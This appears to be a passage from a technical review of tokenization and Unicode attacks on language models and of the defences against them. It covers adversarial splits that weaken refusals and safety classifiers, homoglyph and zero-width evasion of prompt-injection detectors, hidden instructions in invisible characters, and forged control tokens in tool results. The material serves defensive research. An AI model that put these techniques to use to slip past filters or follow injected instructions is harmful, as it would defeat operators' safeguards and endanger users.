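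Other pairs shared a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both began with "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece's own vector.

The rebuilding takes few layers. The last position had most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words in two pieces, and by layer 6 for words in six pieces. Kaplan and colleagues found a much later peak in the same model, at layer 15, but they measured when the vector was most similar to the word's input embedding. Busigin and Pinter measured when the information had arrived, and let the remaining layers process it.

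The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens by rotating vectors, as most recent ones do, needed one to five layers. Older designs that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suspect that attention finds the previous token more easily when it has direct access to relative positions, but they did not test this. Their method covers only English words that have a single token, so it can't show whether models process names and technical terms in the same two steps.

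Some of the mechanism is visible in a model's weights without running the model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 and found that it favours nearby tokens and tokens that commonly belong together. For the piece "tarian", for instance, one part of the layer gave its highest score to "Liber".

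Detokenization gives the model nearly the same internal vector for "po" and "or" as for "poor", even though the embeddings of the two pieces need not resemble the embedding of "poor". An attacker or operator who ranked the neighbours of "poor" in the embedding table might never find either piece. Detokenization therefore strongly supports the third premise, that permitted inputs can have the effect of forbidden ones, at least for ordinary words. Control tokens are a partial exception, since splitting them sharply weakened attacks on three of the four model families that Zhan and colleagues tested.

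The match is also incomplete for ordinary text. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2-7B programming problems under many different splits at successive points in its original training. They measured how far each split moved the vector at the last token from its position under the canonical split. In the early and middle layers, this distance shrank a lot during training but never reached zero. After the final layer's rescaling step, the average distance grew instead. The rescaling adds no information, so this growth shows that the remaining differences became more prominent in the vector that determines the output.

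Those differences affect what the model writes. Jain and colleagues had the instruction-tuned version always choose the most probable next token, so that only the split could change the answer. Different splits of the same problem produced different programs, including correct solutions to some problems that the model had failed with the canonical split.

### When an unusual split weakens safety training

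A model that understands an unusual split may still react to it slightly differently, including in how readily it refuses. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, tested this on three small open models. They left the text of harmful requests unchanged and used an automated search to find splits that made the model more likely to comply. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for relevant answers that did not refuse.

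| Model | AdvBench requests | Malicious requests | Masterkey requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.37 |

The columns are three published collections of harmful requests, and each cell gives the average score with the canonical split, then with the chosen split. The chosen split raised the score in all nine cases. The method beat three established attacks that change or add to the text when used against Llama 3, but at least one of those attacks usually did better against the other two models.

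Geh and colleagues attribute this weakness to a difference in scale between two stages of training. The original training covers an enormous amount of text and uses the whole network, so a word's meaning spreads to its other splits. Later safety training uses far less data, all of it in canonical form, so the habit of refusing may not spread as far. This fits evidence from Zheng and colleagues that models already understand unusual splits before instruction tuning. It remains a hypothesis, because neither group gave a model safety training on varied splits to see whether the weakness disappeared.

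Steger and colleagues came closest to such a test. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on letter puzzles. After normal fine-tuning, random splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly split text made the model far more stable without reducing its accuracy on normal input. It also made the model better at withstanding splits chosen to cause mistakes, provided the training sampled the possible splits evenly. However, they measured correct answers, and the same training might not stabilise refusals.

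Safety classifiers that check a request before the main model answers it have a similar weakness. Geh and colleagues gave LlamaGuard the same splits they had chosen to influence Llama 3, and the share of AdvBench requests it wrongly passed as safe rose from 3.3% to 16.2%. For ShieldGemma the share rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but it offered little protection to begin with, since it missed more than half of the requests in their normal form.

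Attempts to remove knowledge from open-weight models can fail in the same way. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) report that 38.6% of alternative splits brought back an answer that developers had edited or unlearned.

### Who controls the split

All of these attacks require the attacker to choose the token ids. As with soft prompts, anyone who runs an open-weight model can do that. Some hosted services also accept ids from customers, for example for fine-tuning. Someone who can send only text cannot choose the ids, because the server's tokenizer converts the text into the canonical tokens. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks their attack on closed models, and Baser and colleagues limit theirs to models that the attacker can run locally.

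A service that accepts ids can get the same protection by converting them back into text and tokenizing the text again. It has to encode any control tokens in that text as ordinary characters, or it could create the reserved ids it meant to keep out. Geh and colleagues point out that some ids share the same text. In Gemma 2, two different ids both stand for the letter "q", and re-tokenizing can't recover which one the customer sent. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. The Llama 3 count is less alarming than it looks, since 788 tokens that all shared one text would be enough to produce it. The model still receives a canonical sequence, so the loss seems to affect mainly customers with a legitimate reason to send a particular id.

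An attacker limited to text can still change the tokens by changing the text slightly. *TokenBreak* (2025) describes such an attack on classifiers that detect prompt injection, toxic language or spam. Slightly changing the spelling of certain words makes the classifier's tokenizer split them differently, so the classifier no longer recognises them. The message is still understandable to the language model behind the classifier, or to the person who receives the spam. Canonical tokenization doesn't prevent this, because the altered text has its own canonical tokenization.

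The attack exploits how a classifier's tokenizer splits text, so it works only against certain classifiers. Common tokenization methods include BPE, Unigram, and WordPiece, which Google's BERT models use.

These methods choose where to cut in different ways. Suppose a typing error puts a "c" in front of "apple", and the vocabulary contains "c", "apple", "cap" and "ple". WordPiece starts at the left and takes the longest token that fits, which is "cap". That leaves "ple", and the token for "apple" is gone. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so the extra letter can join the start of the word before the rest of the word has come together. Unigram instead gives every token a probability $p$ and chooses the tokenization of the whole string with the highest product:

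$$\hat v=\arg\max_{v_1\cdots v_m=x}\ \prod_{i=1}^{m}p(v_i).$$

If "c" has a probability of 0.01, "apple" 0.001, "cap" 0.0005 and "ple" 0.001, then splitting "capple" into "c" and "apple" gives a product of 0.00001, while splitting it into "cap" and "ple" gives 0.0000005. Unigram therefore chooses the first split, and the classifier still receives "apple", the token it learned to recognise.

A classifier that uses Unigram should therefore be harder to mislead with a stray letter than one that uses WordPiece or BPE, but this protection depends on the token probabilities. If "cap" had a probability of 0.02, its pair would have the higher product and the token for "apple" would be lost. An operator also can't simply switch an existing classifier to Unigram, because the classifier's embeddings are tied to the vocabulary it was trained with.

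## Lookalike and invisible characters

An attacker can change a word's characters without changing how it looks, by replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet or adding a character that takes up no space. A filter that searches for the original word then misses the altered one. Re-tokenizing, which repairs an unusual split, doesn't help because the characters themselves are different. This helps the attacker only if the model can still recognise the word.

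### Four ways to write "pay"

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives every character a number called a code point, usually written as U+ followed by the number in base 16. The Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а", used in Russian, is U+0430, although most fonts draw them identically. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

Zero-width characters have code points but no visible shape. Some of them control whether neighbouring letters join. Compatibility forms are variants of ordinary characters that Unicode includes to represent text from older systems. Full-width letters, which are as wide as Chinese characters, are one example.

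UTF-8, the most common way to store Unicode text, turns each code point into between one and four bytes.

| Version of "pay" | Code points | Bytes | Does NFKC restore "pay"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | U+0070, U+0061, U+0079 | 112, 97, 121 | Nothing to restore |
| Cyrillic "a" | U+0070, U+0430, U+0079 | 112, 208, 176, 121 | No |
| Full-width letters | U+FF50, U+FF41, U+FF59 | 239, 189, 144, 239, 189, 129, 239, 189, 153 | Yes |
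| Zero-width space after "p" | U+0070, U+200B, U+0061, U+0079 | 112, 226, 128, 139, 97, 121 | No |

An exact search for "pay" looks for the bytes 112, 97 and 121 in a row. If the "a" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, the search fails at the second byte, which is now 208.

NFKC, in the last column, is a standard Unicode procedure that replaces compatibility forms with their ordinary equivalents. It converts full-width letters to normal ones because Unicode lists them as variants of the same letters. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "a" because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin "a".

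The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), also known as Technical Standard 39, defines a method that does catch it. The method computes a "skeleton" for each string. After putting the characters in display order, a program separates accents from their letters, deletes characters that are normally invisible, replaces each remaining character with a standard lookalike from a table, and separates any accents again. Two strings are confusable if

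$$\text{skeleton}(X)=\text{skeleton}(Y).$$

For the Cyrillic version of "pay", only the replacement step changes anything. The table maps U+0430 to the Latin "a", so the skeleton is "pay", the same as the Latin word's. For the version with the zero-width space, the deletion step removes that space.

A skeleton is useful for comparing strings but not for replacing them. The table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase "l", so the skeleton of "pay 11" is "pay ll". The table also conflicts with NFKC on 31 of its about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The old-fashioned long "s", for example, becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the table, because it looks like an "f".

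### What the model receives

Letters that look identical to a person may not have similar embeddings in a model, because embeddings depend on training, not on the letters' shapes. If the vocabulary has a single token for "pay", the tokenizer can't use it when the word is written with Cyrillic lookalikes, so it uses other tokens. A model can often recognize a word split into unusual tokens, but these tokens don't spell the word. The model has to infer it from context, such as a nearby mention of an invoice, or from similar substitutions in its training data.

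Older models often handled these characters badly. *Fall of Giants* (2021) introduced an attack that inserted any of 24 zero-width characters into text, and *Invisible Threats* (2023) notes that it affected language tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues extended the idea to homoglyphs and other hidden changes in *Bad Characters* (2022). *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that many of these characters were missing from the models' vocabularies. The tokenizer replaced them with a general "unknown" token or split the surrounding words incorrectly, so the model lost information it needed.

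A tokenizer that starts from all 256 bytes, like GPT-2's, has no unknown characters, so the model always receives tokens that identify the homoglyph, even if they are rare. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chatbots recognise most homoglyphs and replace them with the original characters. Exceptions included a lookalike of the digit 7 that people could read easily but Gemini could not identify. Digits may be particularly hard because context often shows which letter belongs in a word but rarely which digit belongs in a number.

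Zero-width characters also change the tokens. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) illustrates this with a short database command. The invisible characters appear as separate tokens between the words, so a filter that looks for the usual sequence of token ids misses the command.

### Detectors that miss the word

An attacker benefits from any text that the main model understands but the detector in front of it doesn't, as with the altered spellings in *TokenBreak*. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a classification of prompt injections, treats the use of such text as a separate kind of attack, which changes how legible an instruction is when inspected.

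In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors for prompt injections and attempts to bypass safety training. Homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width text each evaded detection between 44% and 76% of the time on average. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the detector labelled a malicious prompt as harmless, so the rates don't show how often a chatbot would have followed the altered prompt.

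Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured how the number of homoglyphs affects a detector for machine-written text based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Replacing 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, let 13% of machine-written texts pass as human. Replacing 20% let 41% pass, and replacing more made no further difference.

A Polish safety classifier was less sensitive to homoglyphs, which changed 5.5% of its predictions (*Baszta*, 2026). Its training data included text altered in the same way, which may explain the difference, although the two classifiers also do different jobs.

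Invisible characters can also cause detectors to flag human writing as machine-written. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) added zero-width characters to human writing and tested it on nine detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. A detector based on how predictable text is to a language model flagged 98% of the altered documents, while two trained classifiers flagged almost none. The 98% rate is probably because a recurring invisible character is easy to predict, which raises the text's average predictability.

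### Obfuscated prompts among the clean ones

A detector might also represent a disguised prompt in almost the same way as a harmless one. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, report signs of this in DistilBERT, a small model. They trained it to sort prompts into four groups, including clean sentences and sentences obfuscated with random combinations of homoglyphs, zero-width characters, emoji and fragments of instructions.

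The detector sorted 99.3% of prompts correctly. Yet its final internal vectors for the closest clean and obfuscated prompts were only 1.02 apart, less than the average distance of 1.71 between two clean prompts. Mashaido and Das conclude that the detector's representation is fragile despite its high accuracy.

The closest pair is weak evidence, because a single unusual prompt can produce it. The average distance between clean and obfuscated prompts was 24.34, with a standard deviation of 4.51, and these two figures allow a rough estimate of how many prompts overlap. Suppose a share $f$ of the obfuscated prompts lie among the clean ones, about 1.7 away from them, and the rest lie farther away by a distance $D$. Then

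$$1.7+(1-f)D=24.34,\qquad D\sqrt{f(1-f)}=4.51.$$

Rearranging the first equation gives $(1-f)D=22.64$. Dividing the second by this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}=\frac{4.51}{22.64}\approx0.20,\qquad f\approx0.04.$$

About 4% of the obfuscated prompts would therefore lie among the clean ones. The same estimate predicts an average distance of about 3.2 between two obfuscated prompts, close to the measured 3.33.

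The detector may have misclassified many of these prompts. It got 0.7% of all prompts wrong, which would be 2.8% of the obfuscated group if the four groups were the same size and every mistake involved an obfuscated prompt. Mashaido and Das argue that the overlap also occurs when the detector is right, and that could still be true of the remaining overlapping prompts. Some prompts may overlap because the random procedure hardly altered them. On this reading, the detector learned to recognise most obfuscation as a distinct kind of text, and the study gives little reason to think that a homoglyph usually produces nearly the same vector as the original letter.

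### A control marker that only looks right

Homoglyphs failed completely as imitations of control tokens when Chang and colleagues used them to rewrite the forged chat template from their ChatInject attack. A person would still have seen the familiar markers, but the models received different characters and different tokens. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo.

| Model | Plain instruction | Lookalike template | Real template |
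|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 1.5% | 17.2% |

The lookalike template produced a gain of half a percentage point in Llama-4 and none in the other two models. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the lookalike and the real template differently. In smaller models from the same families, they found that the lookalike's internal vectors were less similar to the real template's than those of any other company's template.

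Like the main ChatInject experiment, this test can't separate the effect of the characters from that of the token ids, as Zhan and colleagues point out. The result also applies only when the template is thoroughly disguised. When Chang and colleagues instead altered a random 10% of its characters, the attack still did better than plain text on all three models.

Homoglyphs probably work better for ordinary words because the rest of the sentence helps the model guess the altered word. A control marker gets its meaning from its role in chat training, and the surrounding text may do little to restore that meaning once the characters have changed. Homoglyphs are therefore a greater threat to word filters than to control-token filters, at least in these three models.

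### Instructions in invisible characters

An attacker can also encode a whole message in invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid instructions this way in 30 trivia questions. Each instruction asked for a particular wrong answer, so Graves could tell whether a model had followed it. The experiment tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and collected 8,308 answers.

| Conditions | Hidden instruction followed |
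|---|---|
| No tools and no hint | At most 1.1% |
| Python tool, no hint | 0–11% |
| Python tool and an explanation of the code | Up to 98–100% in the most susceptible cases |

The models mostly decoded the message by writing a short program, so they needed both a way to run the program and a reason to write it. Graves put the hint in the system message, which someone who controls only a web page can't edit, so the lower rates better reflect that attacker's chances. Even 11% would be serious for an agent that reads thousands of pages, and more capable models might notice the code without a hint.

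The invisible characters in this attack carry information that the model can decode much as it could a cipher, so the attack doesn't depend on similar embeddings.

### What the defences repair and what they damage

Operators can remove many of these characters before the model or detector reads the text, but most of them also have legitimate uses.

| Defence | Repairs or detects | Misses | Harmless text at risk |
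|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC normalization | Full-width and stylised letters | Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, invisible characters | Superscripts and mathematical letters |
| Replacing lookalikes from a table | Any homoglyph in the table | Homoglyphs missing from it | Russian and Greek words, Greek symbols |
| Rules against mixed scripts | Words that mix alphabets | Words entirely in another alphabet, invisible characters | Formulas and some loanwords |
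| Removing invisible characters | Zero-width characters | Visible lookalikes | Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala, some emoji |
| Reading the rendered text | Both homoglyphs and invisible characters | Harmful wording in plain sight | Code and passwords |

In Creanga and Dinu's test, NFKC alone left the evasion rate for homoglyphs unchanged at 41%. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written commands, notes that NFKC doesn't correct ordinary typing errors either. NFKC can also change the meaning of mathematics, for example by turning 10² into 102.

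Adding a table of common lookalikes cut the evasion rate in Creanga and Dinu's test to 2%. A similar step in *Baszta* reduced the share of changed predictions from 5.5% to zero, although it reversed the same substitutions the developers had made.

A bigger table of lookalike characters isn't necessarily better. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs, chosen to suit the attack they were testing, with the full Unicode list.

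| Measure | 47 pairs | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection after cleaning, relative to unaltered text | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Clean documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list did more damage because it merges characters that differ in ordinary English, such as a capital "I" and a lowercase "l". All the documents were in English, so the damage could be much greater in other languages. Replacing the Cyrillic "a" throughout a Russian message would put Latin letters into a large share of its words, and the main model would have to infer the original words from context. *SilverSpeak* (2024) points out that scientific articles often contain legitimate Greek symbols. An operator can avoid some of this damage by giving the cleaned copy only to the detector and the original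 to the main model.

Rules against mixed scripts leave the text alone and flag suspicious words. The Unicode standard lists the scripts each character can belong to and takes the intersection over the whole string. For "pay" with a Cyrillic "a", this is

$$\{\text{Latin}\}\cap\{\text{Cyrillic}\}\cap\{\text{Latin}\}=\varnothing.$$

No single script contains all three letters, so the string is mixed. But an attacker can write "scope" entirely in Cyrillic letters, which passes the test. Searching for whole words made of lookalike letters isn't practical as a general filter, because the Unicode Consortium warns that it would flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. The basic rule also flags legitimate text, such as the formula Δx, which mixes Greek and Latin, and the Japanese word for T-shirt, which begins with a Latin "T". These rules are meant for names such as web addresses, where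 a strict policy does less harm than it would in conversation. According to *Data interference* (2025), homoglyphs are also widespread in ordinary social media posts.

Removing invisible characters repaired English text most cleanly. When Shill and Nandi combined it with their other cleaning steps, they recovered 97% of the documents exactly, and the false alarm rate, which had risen to 98%, fell back to 1%. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had altered characters in the originals.

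In some languages, however, zero-width characters are part of correct spelling. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width character and "names" without it. Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters in some words, and many emoji use them to join several symbols into one picture. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector for machine-written text, removes the entire Unicode category that contains them. A more careful filter would follow the Consortium's rules for where each joining character can appear, or look for the patterns that hidden messages produce, as Graves suggests.

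Listing every invisible character is also hard. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 were invisible in all three, but other programs may display some of them.

A program can filter lookalike and invisible characters without a list of them by drawing the message as an image and using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text. Invisible characters don't appear in the image, and a Cyrillic "a" in an English word should come back as a Latin one. But OCR can also confuse a lowercase "l" with the digit 1, which could break a password or a line of code, so an operator would have to measure how often this happens on clean text. The OCR system must also be trustworthy, because *Invisible Threats*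 describes a backdoor that makes an OCR system add invisible characters to its output.

The search for banned words has to come last, on the exact text that the tokenizer will receive. If a filter searches before normalization, the full-width version of a banned word passes, and NFKC then turns it into the banned word. Removing a zero-width character after the search can have the same effect. Developers who train a detector may also want to leave the training text as it is. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning it removed the examples of altered text that the detector needed to learn from, while cleaning only new input helped.

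Other encodings need their own decoding steps. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught instructions disguised with homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but missed instructions encoded in Base64 (a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits) or as part of a web address. A scanner can decode each format before it searches, but attackers can put one encoding inside another. The scanner would then have to keep decoding until the text stopped changing and check the result after every step.

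## Guarantees about where text comes from

A scanner that looks for disguised text can miss any disguise its developers didn't expect. But the operator's software assembles the prompt, so it can record which parts came from outside, and a defence can use that record without interpreting the text. The simplest such defence guarantees that no reserved id in the model's input came from untrusted text. Stronger ones mark the source of every token, or keep untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions.

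### The guarantee a tokenizer can give

Let $C$ be the set of reserved ids that a chat template uses, and $E(t)$ the set of ids that an encoder produces for a text $t$. In the definition of Yang and colleagues, an attacker cannot forge control tokens if

$$E(t)\cap C=\varnothing\quad\text{for every text }t.$$

An ordinary tokenizer can't guarantee where text comes from because it uses the same function to encode the template, which must be able to produce control tokens, and messages, which must not produce them.

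The source-aware encoder of Zhan and colleagues encodes the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt separately. A normal tokenizer first searches the text for control tokens, using a table of their written forms, and applies BPE only to the text in between. For the untrusted parts, the encoder uses a copy of the tokenizer without this table, so the written form of a control token goes through BPE like any other text.

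BPE can output only ids from its base vocabulary. In every model that Zhan and colleagues ran, the developers had added the control tokens afterwards, with ids above that range. This guarantees that BPE never turns text into a control token, even in an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

Moonshot's Kimi-K2 needs a different method because five of its control tokens have ids inside the base vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues treat tokenization as a search for a path. Each gap between characters is a point, and each token is an arrow across the characters it spells. Any path from the start of the text to the end is a valid tokenization. The encoder removes the arrows for reserved ids and takes the shortest remaining path. A path always remains because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes. This method kept out all five ids and preserved the text exactly.

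The shortest path can differ from the canonical tokenization. Suppose a tokenizer learned to merge "bc" first, then "ab", then "cd". BPE splits "abcd" into "a", "bc" and "d", but the shortest path is "ab" and "cd". The search could give harmless text an unusual split like this. Models usually handle such splits well but sometimes perform worse on them. An operator could limit this by running the search only when normal BPE produces a reserved id.

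Yang and colleagues use a similar method, which they call nameless tokenization because the control tokens keep their ids and embeddings but no longer have a written form. They also encode each message together with the template's ordinary words, so that the tokens where the two meet don't change. In their test of 16,415 variations on control markers, 27.3% produced a reserved id with ordinary tokenizers, and none did with nameless tokenization.

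The guarantee covers only the step from text to ids. It doesn't apply to a service that accepts ids from customers, and it doesn't stop a model from writing a control token in its own output. Attackers can still use the lookalikes and embedding neighbours that survive re-encoding.

### Mistakes that raise no error

Developers can easily build an encoder that seems to give this guarantee but doesn't. The usual shortcut is the split_special_tokens option in Hugging Face's tokenizer library. It encodes control tokens as ordinary text only if the model's developers declared them "special" in a configuration file. It still encodes any others as single reserved ids, without warning.

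Another shortcut is to skip the table of control tokens by calling the BPE component directly. This also skips the steps that prepare text for BPE. Zhan and colleagues found that this dropped leading spaces, lost some accents and returned nothing for emoji. A developer who tested it only on control markers would see no problem, because those markers consist of plain letters and punctuation.

A correct encoding can also be lost later. If the software turns the safe ids back into text and sends that text to a server, the server's tokenizer may convert the markers into reserved ids. To prevent this, the software has to pass the ids themselves to the model.

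A correct encoder leaves the tokens of untrusted text unchanged if the text contains no control markers. Its effect on ordinary users therefore depends on how often such markers appear in harmless text. Zhan and colleagues found none in 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, or in 17 from InjecAgent, so the encoder changed no tokens for the three models they checked. These outputs were simulated, and a coding assistant that reads documentation about chat templates would see markers more often.

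They also ran 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The agent succeeded in 69.0% of runs with the encoder and 64.9% without it. Since the encoder left the tool outputs unchanged, this gap is probably random variation. The test was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 14 points.

The encoder helps when harmless text contains markers. Yang and colleagues tested how well a model could copy, count and edit control strings. This is difficult with a normal tokenizer, partly because the model can end its reply by writing a control token. Nameless tokenization raised accuracy from 8.5% to 59.9%, compared with 23.0% for replacing each marker with a placeholder and 24.1% for writing it in full-width characters.

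### What the standard option leaves out

The tokens that split_special_tokens misses are often the ones that matter most for agents. Models use control tokens to mark tool calls, tool results and their own reasoning, but many developers don't declare these tokens special. An attacker can then put the marker that ends a tool result in a web page, and a model that reads the page receives the real reserved id even with the option on.

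Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Many shared a tokenizer, so there were 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the 400 models, the option left 1 to 19 such tokens intact, with a median of 4. They counted a token only if an attacker could add its id to a prompt that would not otherwise contain it. The count is a lower bound, because an attacker can also add extra copies of tokens the template already uses.

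| Model | Tool and reasoning tokens the option leaves intact |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

Yang and colleagues found much the same in a separate survey of 256 tokenizers. All of them turned some untrusted text into a reserved id by default, and 56.6% still did so with the option on. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, the figure was 64% of models but only 49% of distinct configurations, because popular designs with many copies raise the share of models. In Yang and colleagues' survey, for example, 85% of the 59 Qwen models were exposed with the option on, but none of the models from Meta, Google or OpenAI were.

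How much this helps an attacker varies by model. Zhan and colleagues built a forged tool result using only tokens that the option misses. Encoding these as ordinary text lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in the four models they tested. Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect in Qwen3.8-27B, where a forged tool result succeeded 66.2% of the time with reserved ids and 14.5% without them. When the system message warned the model to treat the user's text as data, the rates were 53.4% and 0.7%.

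An operator can check the installed version of a library by encoding the written form of every added token with the option on. If any comes back as a single id, the option did not work on that token. The serving software needs the same check. In version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, Zhan and colleagues confirmed that six markers reached the model as reserved ids when they appeared in a user's message or a tool's output.

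### Deleting the markers instead

StruQ, the defence by Chen and colleagues, deletes its control markers from untrusted text repeatedly, because removing one can create another. Every pass that changes the text shortens it, so the filter must eventually stop, and it stops only when no forbidden string remains. If the list of forbidden strings contains every control token, and no later step changes the text, deletion also keeps reserved ids out of the model's input.

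StruQ also deletes pairs of hash signs, which had some success as a fake section marker. They may have worked partly because the real marker's vector started as a copy of the vector for three hash signs, although training later moved the two apart. It may also be because the model had often seen hash signs used for headings. Deleting the pairs damages documents that have such headings. In Markdown, a common format for simple documents, a third-level heading starts with three hash signs. The filter leaves only one, which makes it a top-level heading.

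A filter that deletes a marker gives the same output for text with and without it, so nobody can recover the original. But deletion removes the marker's appearance as well as its id, which helps because models often respond to the appearance alone. The table compares results from Yang and colleagues. An exact copy is a forged user turn that uses the model's real markers, and a lookalike uses slightly altered ones.

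| Attack success rate | No defence | Deletion | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, exact copy | 99.9% | 74.6% | 92.8% |
| Five models, lookalike | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a warning, exact copy | 98.3% | 45.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a warning, lookalike | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B with a warning, exact copy | 99.0% | 0.7% | 23.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B with a warning, lookalike | 23.0% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

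Deletion looks better against exact copies of the markers, especially in Ministral. But the two defences perform almost identically when an attacker who knows about the filter alters the markers slightly. Deletion therefore damages everyone's text for an advantage that holds mostly against careless attackers.

Chen and colleagues relied on training to deal with altered markers. They left half of their training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to any data an example included, and half the time they put a made-up answer and fake markers before it. The correct response always answered only the developer's instruction. After this training, none of their hand-written attacks succeeded more than 2% of the time on Llama-7B or Mistral-7B. Quality hardly changed. The win rate against an older OpenAI model went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7%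 for Mistral.

Automated attacks did much better. When a second language model wrote and refined the injections, they succeeded 9% of the time on the defended Llama and 36% on Mistral. The search guided by the model's gradients succeeded more than half the time on both. The filter's guarantee still held, because the attacks worked without any reserved ids.

### Marking the source of every token

In a standard model, a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, changed this by adding a second vector that depends on the source:

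$$x_j=E_{i_j}+S_{r_j}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the source of token $j$, and $S$ is a table with one row each for system messages, user messages, outside data and the model's own output. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the table adds only 16,384 numbers to the model. The software sets the row, so nothing an attacker writes in an email can change it. This guarantees that the model receives information about the source, but the model can learn to act on it only through training.

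Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on examples that contained no attacks. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the model resisted 50.6% of injections with reserved markers alone and 66.4% with segment embeddings. Against the most effective kind, resistance rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. The quality of the model's answers stayed about the same. The attacks were all fixed in advance, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

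Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested segment embeddings on six models and found much less benefit. The embeddings lowered average success rates for injections in outside data by at most about two percentage points. At the input, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions from data using the model's internal vectors, but in later layers it did little better than on a model without segment embeddings.

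Their alternative, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and applies

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)\mapsto(-x_2,x_1,-x_4,x_3,\dots).$$

For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The length is still 5, and the dot product is $3\times(-4)+4\times3=0$, so the two vectors are at right angles. The same happens with every token. The rotation adds nothing for the model to store, but the model still needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotated vectors mean.

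To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction only when it appeared among the real instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points across models. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the instruction in the data unrotated vectors, which nearly doubled how often the model followed it.

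ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of attacks on standard tests of prompt injection, but its effect differed greatly between models. On one set of attacks, the average fell from 45% to 36%. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, while the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50%. The size of Qwen3-8B's improvement is uncertain because results for its ordinary version varied widely between runs.

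Yang and colleagues later compared three released versions of one model that differed only in how they separated instructions from data.

| Measure | Neither method | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Bare instruction succeeds | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Lookalike markers succeed | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged system message, reserved ids | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
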